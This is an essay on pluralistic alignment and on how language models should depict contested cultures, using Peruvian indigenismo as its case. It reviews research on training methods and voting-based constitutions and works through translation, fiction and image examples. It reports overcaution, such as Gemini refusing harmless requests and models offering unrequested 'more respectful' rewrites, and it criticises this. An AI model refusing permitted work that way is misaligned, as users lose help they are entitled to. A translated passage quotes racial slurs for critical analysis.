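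A single picture can't accommodate several standards the way a long answer can. A teacher who asks for an illustration of Andean villagers wants one image, and it can't show a woman as silent and enduring, show her relaxing with a beer, and also leave her out because the artist declined to paint her. A model could offer two or three pictures in different styles, or describe the range of views in a caption.

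### Answering from a chosen perspective

A model has steerable pluralism if, when asked to respond from any perspective the developer allows, its response is consistent with that perspective or follows from it. A user could ask the model to answer the art question as a Lima art historian would, or as a villager would.

The second request is risky because a model that has learned about villagers largely from outsiders' books may produce a villager who talks about patience, the soil and the ancestors. That would be Sabogal's idea of a villager, made more persuasive by the first person. The answer would also differ clearly from the model's default, so a test that checked only whether the output changed would count it as a success. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* instead makes fidelity to the perspective the criterion, which only people who know the perspective can judge.

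Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined perspectives can stereotype people or hide the differences between them. Later work supports the warning. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) used a model to infer short descriptions of people's values from their judgements, then grouped people by these descriptions. The groups predicted individual judgements far better than demographic groups of the same size. Asking for the view of "someone who thinks insiders should depict their own community" is therefore likely to work better than asking for the view of "a Quechua villager". It also avoids attributing the opinion to everyone who speaks Quechua.

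Asking for a named source's view is safer still, because the answer can be checked. If a user requests Fausto Reinaga's case against indigenismo, a teacher can compare the answer with his book. If a user instead asks for a whole population's view, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model may need to give an Overton window for that population, which here means the range of views among villagers.

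They also think that a single model may be unable to satisfy all the definitions at once, since a model that always explains four views is not sampling one view in proportion to how many people hold it. The conflict is smaller in practice, because different requests call for different behaviour. For a general question about indigenista art, an Overton answer with an evidence test is the best default, because it is the only option under which every reader learns what the people depicted think. A user who names a perspective should get an answer from that perspective. If a user asks how many people hold each view, the model can report the percentages without varying its answer from user to user.

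### How training narrows the range

A developer who wants a model to accommodate several standards has to counteract a side effect of training. The first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, preserves some of the variety among writers. Sorensen and colleagues argued that the second stage, in which developers train the model towards preferred answers, tends to concentrate probability on a few answers.

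They tested this with multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a personality questionnaire, comparing models before and after the second stage. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51. For the larger of two Llama 2 models, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The only exception was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. However, OpenAI had withdrawn the original versions, and the researchers could not confirm that the two they used were a before-and-after pair.

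Those models are now old, but the effect persisted in later ones. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared the calibration of Gemma and Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, the part of the second stage that teaches a model to follow requests. A model is well calibrated if answers it gives a 30 per cent probability occur about 30 per cent of the time. In all ten comparisons, the tuned version was worse calibrated. Sorensen adds that instruction tuning makes models harder to steer towards subjective judgements and leads them to repeat one answer where many would be valid. Developers can't simply skip it, because untuned models follow instructions poorly.

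Spectrum Tuning trains a model on more than 40 datasets in which it has to infer from examples what kind of answers to give and how varied they should be. Models trained this way had the best calibration in 9 of 15 comparisons. On multiple-choice tasks outside their training data, their probabilities fitted people's answers better than those of untuned models in 14 of 15 cases and tied in the other. Their accuracy matched the untuned models' in ten cases, improved in three and fell in two. The method mostly recovers the range of answers that the model had before tuning, while keeping the model usable.

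Calibration helps less with a contested record than one would expect from the numbers. Outsiders wrote most of the usable text about Andean villages, so even a perfectly calibrated model will mainly reproduce outsiders' disagreements in the right proportions and will seldom produce the villagers' view.

Other researchers train directly for Overton pluralism. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with several smaller models, each trained on one community's texts, and used a further model to merge the smaller models' comments into one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces these with a single small model that learns to give several perspectives. The single model needs less computing power to run, but the older design makes it easier to complain about a portrayal. A Quechua organization could inspect the texts used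 to train a Quechua community model and ask for changes, whereas the single model has no separate part that corresponds to the community.

According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, the three forms of pluralism make different empirical claims and so need different kinds of evidence. For Overton pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues suggest measures such as recall (coverage), the share of reasonable views that a response includes, and precision (validity), the share of the response's views that are reasonable. An answer about indigenista art that left out only the villagers' view would have perfect validity and a coverage of three quarters. If a benchmark weighted each view by the number of people who held it, coverage would rise to 97 per cent. A coverage score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts views or people.

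### Giving a model explicit norms

Two systems from 2026 try to make models follow local norms when giving advice on how to behave, such as what to wear or when to open a present. Neither deals with depictions of groups, but a developer could adapt them to write rules like "in this region, do not use *indio*".

In *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model, the generator, reads the user's situation and writes down at most a few norms that apply. A second model, which the researchers leave unchanged, receives those norms along with the question and writes the reply. If a user asks for sunscreen advice and the generator supplies a norm about dress, the reply might also recommend suitable clothing. The researchers trained the generator on 1,290 examples based on 610 norms. For many norms, they wrote one scene in which nobody has acted yet, one in which someone follows the norm and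 one in which someone breaks it, to teach the generator to recognize the norm in all three.

On SafeWorld, a set of 483 questions with reference norms, a small model mentioned a relevant norm in 52.4 per cent of its answers unaided and 76.8 per cent with the generator's help. The same generator helped all fourteen models tested on SafeWorld, by between 13.5 and 36.4 percentage points. The training itself may have contributed less than these figures suggest. Two people scored answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system wrote them. An untrained generator that had seen three examples scored 75 per cent and the trained one 73, a difference well within the margin of error.

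*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds norms into the training signal instead. The researchers collected about 1,600 norms from 19 cultures and had AI models turn them into 4,192 social situations in which the norm matters but nobody states it. A strong model scored many possible replies against the norm, and the researchers used the scores to train a reward model, which rates how culturally appropriate a reply is. They then used the reward model to train other models. On a test of 222 situations, scored from 1 to 5, one small Qwen model improved from 3.27 to 3.69, and to 3.86 when the training also rewarded it for identifying the right norm. General-purpose reward models were less reliable, and some made the models trained with them much worse on a second test of cultural behaviour.

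In one of their examples, a colleague receives a present at a farewell in a German workplace. The method gives a high score to a reply that recommends opening it in front of the group. It gives a low score to a polite reply that suggests thanking everyone warmly and opening the present later in private, because this breaks the reference norm. General reward models preferred the second reply.

That is useful if the norm is right and nearly everyone shares it. The dance that Alejandro Condori's troupe performed in Cuzco would be a harder case. If the dataset contained Condori's rule that dancers should hide the sexual meaning, the reward model would score accurate descriptions of other troupes' performances lower, and the other troupes' rule would do the same to descriptions of his. Either way, the training would treat one side's position in a dispute as the standard of the whole culture.

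Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could present a country or community as culturally uniform, or treat a common practice as an obligation. They add that the system has no explicit way to resolve conflicting norms, and that agreement with the reference norms is not the same as endorsement by a community. They want users to be able to contest a norm or decline advice based on it. Yuan and colleagues describe their norms as contextual references and caution against using them to make assumptions about individuals. The size of the data supports both teams' warnings, since NORMCRAFT's 610 norms cover 124 countries and regions, an average of about five each. A developer who adapted either method to depictions would at least have to allow several norms for a single situation and name the people who hold each one.

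### A constitution written by vote

All these methods take the developer's choice of norms as given. Another approach lets people outside the company decide the rule. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the American public to help write a constitution for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

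The organizers recruited 1,002 adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region, but not by race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, since participants in an earlier trial had submitted off-topic statements. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organizers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the organizers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant items, 275 statements remained.

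Polis places participants who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into opinion groups, in this case two. The researchers ranked the statements by how well both groups liked them and kept the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. They then trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, people found the two models equally helpful and harmless, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories on a standard test.

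The statements that the researchers left out are more relevant to disputes about respect. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights. Another was that it should "prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare". Each appealed much more to one group than to the other, so the researchers included neither in the constitution. The constitution therefore did not answer a real question about values that the two groups had identified.

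A vote on depictions would probably end the same way. Suppose 95 per cent of each group agrees that an AI should represent peoples with respect. Suppose also that 85 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other want it to follow the depicted people's standard, and roughly the reverse proportions prefer historians' standard. The general statement would pass easily, and both specific ones would fail. The public would have written a rule much like the one OpenAI's staff wrote, which calls for respect but doesn't specify whose standard to use.

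### Thirty people and a consensus score

To rank statements, Huang and colleagues used Polis's *group-aware consensus*. For a statement s and opinion groups 1 to k, the score is

GAC(s) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where p is the estimated probability that a random member of a group agrees with s. Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the documentation by the organization that maintains Polis, gives the estimate as

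p = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added numbers give a group that has not voted yet a value of one half. Because the score is a product, one group's low value pulls it down however strongly the other groups support the statement. This is meant to prevent a majority from simply outvoting the rest. In the American experiment, the lowest-scoring statement to enter the constitution scored about 0.72.

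Suppose 922 of the 970 outsiders and 1 of the 30 villagers, the same 1,000 people as before, agree with the statement "An AI should describe indigenista art as a tribute unless the user asks for criticism". Overall support is above 92 per cent. The table shows the score under two ways of dividing these people into groups.

| Opinion groups | Agree votes | Estimates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 970 outsiders; 30 villagers | 922; 1 | 0.950; 0.063 | 0.06 |
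| 500 outsiders; 470 outsiders with 30 villagers | 475; 448 | 0.948; 0.894 | 0.85 |

The villagers' objection defeats the statement if they form their own group, but the statement passes comfortably if the software puts them in a larger one, even though no votes have changed. The second outcome is quite likely for such a small number of people. Polis groups participants by their votes on everything, so villagers who agree with other participants about privacy, honesty and medical advice will be grouped with them, even if they disagree strongly about art. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups, and states on its page *Opinion Group* that there is no single right way to find them.

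The veto is also open to anyone. If 30 people who thought some races naturally inferior formed a group, they could block a statement against expressing that view. The score protects any minority the software detects, whether or not the statement concerns that minority.

### What has followed since 2023

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI still write their companies' specifications, but researchers have learned more about the voting method.

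Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with full voting records. Polis looks for two to five groups, and it found two in 85 of the 114 conversations that reported a number. Gelauff then recalculated the groups from the final votes, without the intermediate steps that Polis takes as votes arrive. Of 112 conversations, 70 kept the same number of groups, 33 had more and 9 had fewer. The number of groups therefore depends partly on how the software calculates it, though these counts do not measure how often a small minority was absorbed into a larger group.

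The number of groups affects which statements pass. If 90 per cent of every group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. Under the American experiment's threshold, it would enter the constitution with two or three groups but not with four. An organizer who uses a fixed threshold should therefore recalculate the groups in several ways and report which statements pass every time.

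Organizers also influence a conversation before any votes are counted. Gelauff found that they wrote a median of 23 opening statements, and that about half of the organizers reviewed new statements before participants could see them, showing only those they approved. Polis is also designed to show popular statements far more often than unpopular ones. After ten votes, a statement that everyone liked would have 121 times the priority of an equally polarizing statement that everyone disliked, although a software error suspended this ranking between March 2025 and July 2026. If the first ten people to vote on a villager's proposal disagreed with it, few others might see it.

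Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object to relying on one division of the participants and propose using many. To score a statement, they take each of the other statements in turn, divide people into those who approve of it and those who don't, and measure how much support the statement being scored has on each side. The final score is the average over all these divisions. In their smallest example, four of six voters approve of statement X, and two approve of statement Y. Half of Y's supporters and three quarters of its opponents approve of X. Multiplying the two rates gives X a score of 3/8, and taking the lower one gives it 1/2.

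Removing votes from the data changed their scores much less than Polis's, which matters because most participants vote on only some of the statements. But averaging makes a small group's objection count for less. Suppose the 30 villagers vote differently from everyone else on only 10 of 275 statements. Under the rule that takes the lower rate, the tribute statement would score about 0.03 on those ten divisions and about 0.92 on the other 265, for an average of 0.89. The villagers' influence would no longer depend on how the clustering happened to group participants, but they would lose their veto.

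Another platform, Remesh, lets the organizer name the groups beforehand, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peace-building project, and scores each statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. If the organizer named the villagers as a group, the tribute statement would score 0.03 however few there were. The organizer would have to decide who counts as a villager, and would give 30 people a veto over every statement in the conversation, including those about medical advice.

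No formula can determine how much a small group's objection should count, so someone has to choose. Sorensen and colleagues make that choice explicit in what they call a jury-pluralistic benchmark, which records each person's rating of an answer and lets the user set how strongly the combined score penalizes inequality between ratings. Suppose the 970 outsiders rate a text at 0.9 and the 30 villagers at 0.1. A plain average gives 0.88. A geometric mean, which penalizes low ratings more, gives 0.84. Counting only the lowest rating gives 0.1. A developer who publishes a single score should say which rule produced it, and publishing the villagers' rating separately would be better.

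In a rule about depictions, the weight given to a people's view can depend partly on the subject. Their view is close to decisive on their own name and private ceremonies, so the organizer could designate them as a group there and give them a veto. On what happened in 1921 or what a painter achieved, their approval rate could appear beside the others without a veto. Dividing the rule by subject could also make use of statements that a consensus score would discard. "Follow the depicted people's standard" and "follow the historians' standard" contradict each other as general rules, but a constitution could adopt both if it applied the first to names and ceremonies and the second to the reporting of events. Participants could then vote on where the boundary lies.

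## Four requests worked through under rival standards

A rule that gives villagers the most authority over names and historians the most over events still has to be applied to particular requests. Suppose a secondary-school student wants indigenismo explained, a translator sends a passage of fiction from the 1910s, a writer wants a short story in the indigenista style, and a teacher wants two pictures of an Andean villager, one set in 1930 and one set today. All four requests draw on the same disputed record, but a choice that suits one can spoil another.

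### The order of decisions

A model, or a person checking its answer, can take the decisions in this order:

1. Identify the task. A report states what happened and who thought what. A translation carries someone's words into another language, an imitation adopts someone's manner, and a depiction makes a new portrait.
2. Separate fact from evaluation. "She owed the estate a week's labour" is a factual claim, while "she bore it nobly" also judges her.
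3. Give each norm a date and an owner. "Sabogal's circle thought regional dress dignified in 1930" can be checked, but "regional dress is dignified" can't.
4. Choose names, using the most specific one that the evidence supports.
5. Decide whether to mention the dispute, and at what length.
6. Ask the user a question only if the possible replies would lead to materially different answers.

The task comes first because it limits what the later decisions can change. The writer of a report can choose a better name than *indio*, but in a translation the word is part of the text. A model that chose names before considering the task would replace the word in both.

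The length of a note should depend on what the reader is likely to misunderstand. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user who has mentioned living in the United States asks whether all lives matter. The model says yes and adds that people have used the phrase to reject the premise of the Black Lives Matter movement. When a user asks a similar question in Korean, the model just says yes, since the background might not be relevant. By the same reasoning, a historian of Peruvian art who wants a caption in Sabogal's style needs no warning about indigenismo, but a teacher who has never heard of the movement probably does.

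OpenAI also gives examples of when a model should ask a question first and when it should just answer. If a user wants a Valentine's card for a husband, the model should ask about him, because a generic card would be nearly useless. If a user wants to know about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for the city in New York and mention that there are others. Few teachers could answer "Which standard of respect would you like?", so a better question is "Is this for 1930 or for today?", because the clothes, tools and houses would all be different.

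### Explaining indigenismo to a student

This is a report, and the student's age and purpose are clear enough that the model can answer without asking anything:

Indigenismo was a movement in Latin American politics, art and scholarship that was strongest in the first half of the twentieth century. Its members, most of whom were not Indigenous, argued against the belief that Indigenous people were naturally inferior. In Peru, José Sabogal painted highland villagers as grave and enduring. In Mexico, officials set up rural schools and supported crafts, but wanted Indigenous people to merge into a mixed nation. Critics such as the Bolivian writer Fausto Reinaga, who was of Quechua and Aymara descent, later objected that outsiders had taken the place of Indigenous authors. Other Indigenous people used the movement's ideas and institutions for their own purposes. Indigenous people also spoke for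 themselves during this period. In 1921, when officials called villagers rebels, delegates from Livitaca in Peru replied in a newspaper that they wanted justice and planned no uprising.

The answer states as fact what admirers and critics both accept, such as who led the movement, and attributes the main objection to Reinaga. It calls Sabogal's figures "grave and enduring" because that describes how they look, while "dignified" would have endorsed them. It spends several sentences on the dispute because a student asking what indigenismo was needs to know about it. It mentions the belief that Indigenous people were inferior only as something the movement opposed. Giving racial theorists their own paragraph for balance would present a discredited theory as one side of a live debate.

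An explanation written to the standard of 1940 would stop after the schools and crafts and describe the mixed nation as a promise of equality. Scholars today would accept most of the sample, though some would want a sentence on Peruvian indigenistas who opposed the state. A writer who followed Reinaga would begin with the Livitaca delegates and introduce indigenismo as something outsiders said about people who were already speaking for themselves. The artisans who went to Pátzcuaro in 1940 might have preferred a kinder account, so "the group's standard" supports more than one text here. Someone committed to plain description would object to the word "but" in the sentence about Mexico, because it implies that merging people into a mixed nation counts against the schools. Replacing it with "and" would leave that judgement to the student.

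OpenAI's objectivity rule settles much of this, but not which view comes first, and a reader who stops after two sentences will learn only the first view. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which call for treating them respectfully and transparently and protecting them more from harmful material. These principles mainly concern dangers such as self-harm and violent roleplay. The model should still answer if the student asks a follow-up question about forced labour on the estates.

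Anthropic's preference for balanced information and neutral terms would lead to much the same explanation. However, *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access models and says that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. A school publisher using a specialized model would need to check what applies.

### Translating a racial insult

Suppose the translator's passage includes this sentence, invented here in the style of the 1910s:

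> —¡Indio bruto! —gritó el administrador, un cholo de manos gordas, y la indiada bajó la cabeza, sumisa como una recua.

A faithful translation might read:

> "Stupid Indian!" shouted the manager, a cholo with fat hands, and the crowd of Indians lowered their heads, as docile as a string of mules.

In a chat, the model could add a short note:

> *Cholo* here means a person of Indigenous origin who has taken on urban ways, and the tone is contemptuous. *Indiada* means Indians as a mass, and "rabble" would be a harsher translation.

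In the passage, the manager shouts the insult, but the narrator compares the workers to mules. A novelist can have a character use an insult to condemn it, but the narrator's comparison is harder to excuse. Readers need both phrases intact to judge the author.

A model trained to avoid offence might instead write: "'You fool!' shouted the manager, a mestizo with fat hands, and the Indigenous workers lowered their heads." This version is unfaithful to the original, though it reads well and insults nobody. The manager's contempt is no longer racial, the mules are missing, and the narrator sounds like a journalist of the 2020s. A critic could not use it as evidence of how such novels demeaned villagers.

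The candidate standards mostly affect what surrounds the translation:

| Standard | What would change |
|---|---|
| The period | No note, since readers in the 1910s would have known the words |
| Scholars today | *Cholo* and *indiada* stay in Spanish, with a fuller note on each |
| The people depicted | An Indigenous critic might write the introduction, or an Indigenous publisher might leave the passage out of an anthology |
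| The audience | An edition for young children might shorten the scene and say on the cover that it is an adaptation |
| Human rights | Nothing, since translating contempt doesn't endorse it |

None of them justifies changing the wording without telling anyone. A publisher can cut or adapt a passage openly, so a reader who wants the original knows to look for it.

OpenAI's rules support the faithful version. When translating, the model should not change any aspect of the text that the user didn't ask it to change. In a chat it may point out that changes seem warranted, but if a developer's program asks for the translation alone, the model should add no comment. The model could therefore include a note on *cholo* in a chat but not in the program's output, so a publisher using such a program has to arrange for notes separately.

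The model is probably allowed to translate the insult. The root-level ban on hateful content makes an exception for criticism and teaching, but a novel may be neither. However, another root-level rule allows the model to translate "restricted or sensitive content" that the user has supplied, because the user already has it. OpenAI gives erotica and gore as examples of sensitive content, but it places the rule on hateful language under the same heading, which suggests that the permission covers the insult too. An example involving a historical novel would remove the doubt. The permission covers only text that the user includes directly, so someone who gave the novel's title and asked for its most insulting page in English couldn't rely on it.

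### A story in the indigenista manner

The writer has asked for an imitation, and the words "in the indigenista manner" already choose a point of view. The story should have a harsh landscape, an injustice and probably an educated visitor:

> The cold came down from the peaks before the light did. Tomasa was already sweeping another man's barley into his sacks. Her father had borrowed the price of a mule from the estate. The mule had died, and then her father, but the debt remained. A young doctor from Lima got down from his horse and took off his hat to her, which no gentleman had ever done. "Who allows this?" he asked. Tomasa said nothing. The last visitor to ask her that had written down her answer, and by harvest time the overseer could recite it.

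The rival standards lead to different endings. Many readers in the 1920s would have admired this one:

> Tomasa said nothing. She looked at the mountain, as patient as the stones her ancestors had raised, and the doctor knew that he would have to speak for her.

A writer guided by what villagers of the period published about themselves might prefer this:

> Tomasa took a folded paper from her shawl. It was a letter to the judge in Cuzco, and eleven families had signed it. "You have a horse," she said. "You could take it."

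All three versions meet a minimum standard based on human rights. The version with the ancestors is the most typical, and a literature student studying the devices of the period might want it for that reason. The letter works better as a response to indigenismo than as an imitation of it, so a user who asked for the indigenista style could fairly complain. The sample's ending is the best default. It keeps the silent villager but gives her a reason for her silence, as Lázaro Cárdenas did at Pátzcuaro, so it stays within the movement's range.

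One sentence after the story is enough: "This follows the indigenista fiction of the early twentieth century, which was mostly written by outsiders, and the story could also be told from Tomasa's side." OpenAI tells its models to avoid excessive disclaimers, and a writer who used the movement's name may know more about it than a longer note could cover.

OpenAI's exemption for creative work means the model should write the story, but it doesn't specify how. The closest guidance is about accents. If a user asks for an explanation of cloud computing in a Mexican accent, the model should use a realistic one. OpenAI's example of a violation exaggerates the accent and compares the cloud to a tortilla factory. The model should adopt the style the user requested without adding stereotypes.

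This helps only partly with indigenista fiction, because some of the stereotypes are part of the style. Readers might not recognize a story as indigenista if no villager suffers in it. The model can still leave out stereotypes that the request doesn't imply, such as panpipes at dawn, a llama in every scene, or broken Spanish for a woman who would be speaking fluent Quechua.

If the writer had asked only for a story about an Andean villager in 1930, the task would be a depiction, and the request would not specify the indigenista style. A model that used that style anyway would be presenting its own default as the user's choice.

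### A picture for 1930 and a picture for today

A picture has to show details that a written answer can leave out, such as a person's sex. In OpenAI's example, a user asks what to ask "my nurse", and the model should avoid calling the nurse "her". The teacher's two pictures are likely to hang side by side, so pupils will take any difference between them as a result of the date. It makes sense to keep the sitter's age, sex and pose the same in both.

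Image brief for 1930:

> A woman of about forty from a Quechua-speaking village near Cuzco sits for a portrait that she has paid for. She wears a wool skirt, a shawl and the hat of her district, all copied from dated photographs. She looks at the viewer and is at ease. The studio backdrop is plain, with no mountains or ruins. The image is an ink drawing.

Image brief for today:

> A woman of about forty from the same village sits in the same pose outside the shop she runs. She wears a fleece jacket and trousers. Behind her are a delivery motorcycle and a shelf of school notebooks. The image is an ink drawing in the same style.

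A realistic black-and-white photograph would suit 1930 better in some ways, but people online could mistake it for a lost work by Martín Chambi. A drawing is less likely to deceive anyone. The caption should still say that an AI system made the pictures and what the clothes are based on.

Several details would change under other standards:

| Standard | The picture for 1930 | The picture for today |
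|---|---|---|
| Sabogal's circle | A weathered face, lowered eyes and a mountain behind her | Much the same picture, since the figure belongs to no particular year |
| Scholars today | Evidence of her work and debts as well as her Sunday clothes | One of several pictures, including a villager who has moved to the city |
| The people depicted | The pose and clothes that a customer would have chosen | Possibly festival dress, if the village prefers it |
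| Plain description | The clothes that appear most often in local photographs | The clothes that most women there wear on a working day |

The row for the people depicted shows how well-meaning outsiders can misjudge what residents want. Someone who has read criticism of pictures that make villagers look timeless may insist on a fleece jacket and a motorcycle, but residents asked to choose a picture of their village might prefer embroidered skirts. If they do, the teacher can use that picture and add "dressed for the festival" to the caption.

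For an illustrator, OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty is more useful than its objectivity rule. If the teacher had left out the date, the model could have drawn one period and stated its assumption, or drawn both. Neither company's documents settle whether to draw a fleece or an embroidered skirt.

### What went wrong with Gemini in February 2024

Image generators once erred mainly by repeating the most common pictures in their training data, so nearly every chief executive they produced was a white man. In July 2022 OpenAI adjusted DALL·E 2 to show more varied people when a prompt such as "firefighter" didn't specify race or gender. Google later tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people too.

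In February 2024 users began asking Gemini for pictures of people from the past. The results for a German soldier in 1943 included a Black man and an Asian woman in uniforms like the Nazi army's. Pictures of the founders of the United States included people who weren't white. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a blog post the next day. The company had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests that clearly shouldn't produce one. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for people in a particular historical or cultural setting should get an accurate picture of it.

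Some critics attributed the images to political bias, while Google described a tuning error. The two explanations are compatible, since someone had to decide which requests should show a range of people. Showing a range is a reasonable default for "a firefighter" with no date, but the system also did it for requests that specified a year and an army. Dating each norm is meant to prevent that mistake.

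Google's phrase "clearly should not" applies to a German army unit in 1943, but many historical scenes are less clear. Lima in 1930 had residents of African, Chinese and Japanese descent, so a street scene in which everyone looked like the people in Sabogal's portraits would also be inaccurate. A generator needs information about the particular place as well as the year.

In August 2024 Google began letting users generate images of people again, starting with paying subscribers, but it still excluded realistic pictures of identifiable individuals and of children. During 2025 both OpenAI and Google built image generation more closely into their chat models, so a user can correct a hat or a building in the next message. Google's Nano Banana Pro, released that November, can also look up facts through Google Search.

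Better facts haven't stopped image models from producing stereotypes. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported on dozens of attempts to get Nano Banana Pro to show a volunteer helping children in Africa. All but two of the pictures showed a white woman surrounded by Black children. Each such picture is historically possible, so looking up facts wouldn't have caught the stereotype, which becomes visible only when someone looks at the whole set.

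### Generated pictures of Aboriginal Australians

The Australian media researchers Tama Leaver and Suzanne Srdarov found a similar pattern in pictures of Indigenous people. In 2024 they gave five image generators 55 prompts about Australia and collected about 700 pictures, publishing the results in 2025. For "an Australian's house", Meta's system drew a brick suburban home with a pool. For "an Aboriginal Australian's house", it drew a grass-roofed hut on red earth, with Aboriginal-style designs on the walls and a fire pit in front. The difference was still there when they repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025.

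Neither prompt mentioned the past, but the word "Aboriginal" was enough to produce a house from the past. Most Aboriginal Australians live in cities and towns. The designs on the walls may have come from pictures that admire Aboriginal art, which would make the hut an example of praise that shows people as if they belonged to the past.

A dispute in early 2026 was mainly about who was entitled to portray an Aboriginal person. A social-media account called Bush Legend posted short films about Australian animals, presented by an AI-generated man who looked Aboriginal. The account's creator lived in New Zealand. Tamika Worrell, an Aboriginal scholar at Macquarie University, objected that people were using AI to imitate Aboriginal identity without involving or answering to any community. The account replied, through the same character, that it didn't represent any culture or group.

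The disclaimer did little to answer Worrell's objection, because viewers could still see the appearance the creator had chosen for the presenter. If the videos were only about animals, a presenter of any appearance would have worked. It is also worth asking whether the teacher's pictures need to show a villager, as they would for a lesson on villagers but not for an advertisement for mountain water.

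### How failures show in an answer

Most failures leave a sign that a reader can find without knowing how the model works:

| Failure | What it looks like | A repair |
|---|---|---|
| A lecture no one asked for | The note about indigenismo is longer than the story | Cut it to one sentence and put it last |
| Balance between unequal positions | "Some thought Indians inferior, while others disagreed" | Present the belief as the error the movement opposed |
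| Silent modernizing | "Indigenous workers" in a translation from the 1910s | Restore the original term and explain it once |
| One voice presented as the group's | "The Quechua believe", on the strength of one poet | Name the poet |
| Praise that freezes people in the past | "They keep the wisdom of their ancestors" | Give the year, and what someone does for a living |
| Needless refusal | An offer to write "a more respectful story" instead | Write the story that the user asked for |

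Silent modernizing and frozen praise are the easiest to miss because every word may be polite. A reader can detect modernizing only by comparing the translation with the original. To check for frozen praise, a reader can change the date in the text from 1930 to 1830. If nothing becomes false, the text probably contains too little about the people who were alive in 1930.

Refusal is harder to judge, because some people want AI systems to stay silent. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries, conducted for Google. The share who said some aspects of their own culture should never appear in generative AI tools ranged from 23 per cent in Mexico to 43 per cent in Cameroon, where only 56 people took part. Across countries, respondents considered an inaccurate result more harmful than no result.

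This weakens the case for always producing something. If a model knows almost nothing about a village's ceremony, inventing a version may well be worse than admitting that it doesn't know. But no country had a majority in favor of keeping any aspect of its culture out of AI tools, and many people were unsure. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, found broad agreement with the Model Spec, under which models should not avoid a subject merely because it is sensitive. People can support that general rule and still want an exception for their own prayers.

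The exceptions they named ranged from religious practices, which came up in every country, to painful events such as slavery in the United States and massacres in Indonesia. One respondent in Brazil listed the struggles and resistance of Indigenous and Afro-Brazilian peoples. A model that applied this exception to Peru would have to remove the Livitaca delegates from the student's explanation and leave only the painters and officials. The survey used national samples and included no Andean country, so it can't show what Quechua-speaking villagers want.

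van Liemt and colleagues propose two tiers. A model would not depict the most sacred things, such as certain rituals and prayers, and would depict other religious and cultural objects only when it could do so very accurately. This fits the four requests fairly well. None of them involves a private ceremony, and all of them can be answered from evidence, so refusing any of them would be needless. If the writer wanted Tomasa to take part in a rite that her village keeps from outsiders, the story could follow her to the door and stop there.

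The researchers also suggest adjusting how often a model refuses according to the user's location. For depictions of a group, that could protect the wrong people. A student in Lima and a student in Berlin might ask about the same ceremony. The village that holds it would have the same reasons for privacy in both cases, so the model should base its decision on whose ceremony it is.

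## Testing depictions and revising the rule

A developer whose model writes thousands of handouts needs a way to test them, because reading each one is impractical. Any test of respect, like the rule itself, relies on somebody's standard. Some tests compare a model's answers to survey questions with those of people in different countries. In others, the people depicted judge the model's depictions.

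### Whose values the models already express

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, took 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and moral attitudes, and compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers with averages from 90 countries. The questions covered topics on which countries differ most, such as homosexuality, religion and military rule. Claude answered each question on the survey's own scale. It also responded to a user asking for advice about a related dilemma, such as how to respond to a gay son when the grandparents disapprove, and another instance of Claude estimated which answer on the scale the advice implied.

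Claude's survey answers correlated most strongly with Germany's (0.86) and least with Libya's (0.28). The United States ranked fourteenth. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's answer fell outside the range of all 90 national averages. Such an answer can still be common among individuals. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude answered 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. A country can average 10 only if every respondent chooses 10, but many people must have chosen 10 in the country that averaged 9.02.

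Pourdavood also added "I'm writing to you from [country]" to the requests for advice, using 12 different countries. In three quarters of the cases that could be compared with local survey data, the position implied by the advice did not change. When it did change, it moved towards the country's average 60 per cent of the time. But one sentence is a weak cue, and none of the 12 countries was in Latin America. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) sets up a fuller test, with 101 survey questions, four kinds of prompt, seven languages and newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It covers Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, but not Peru or Bolivia.

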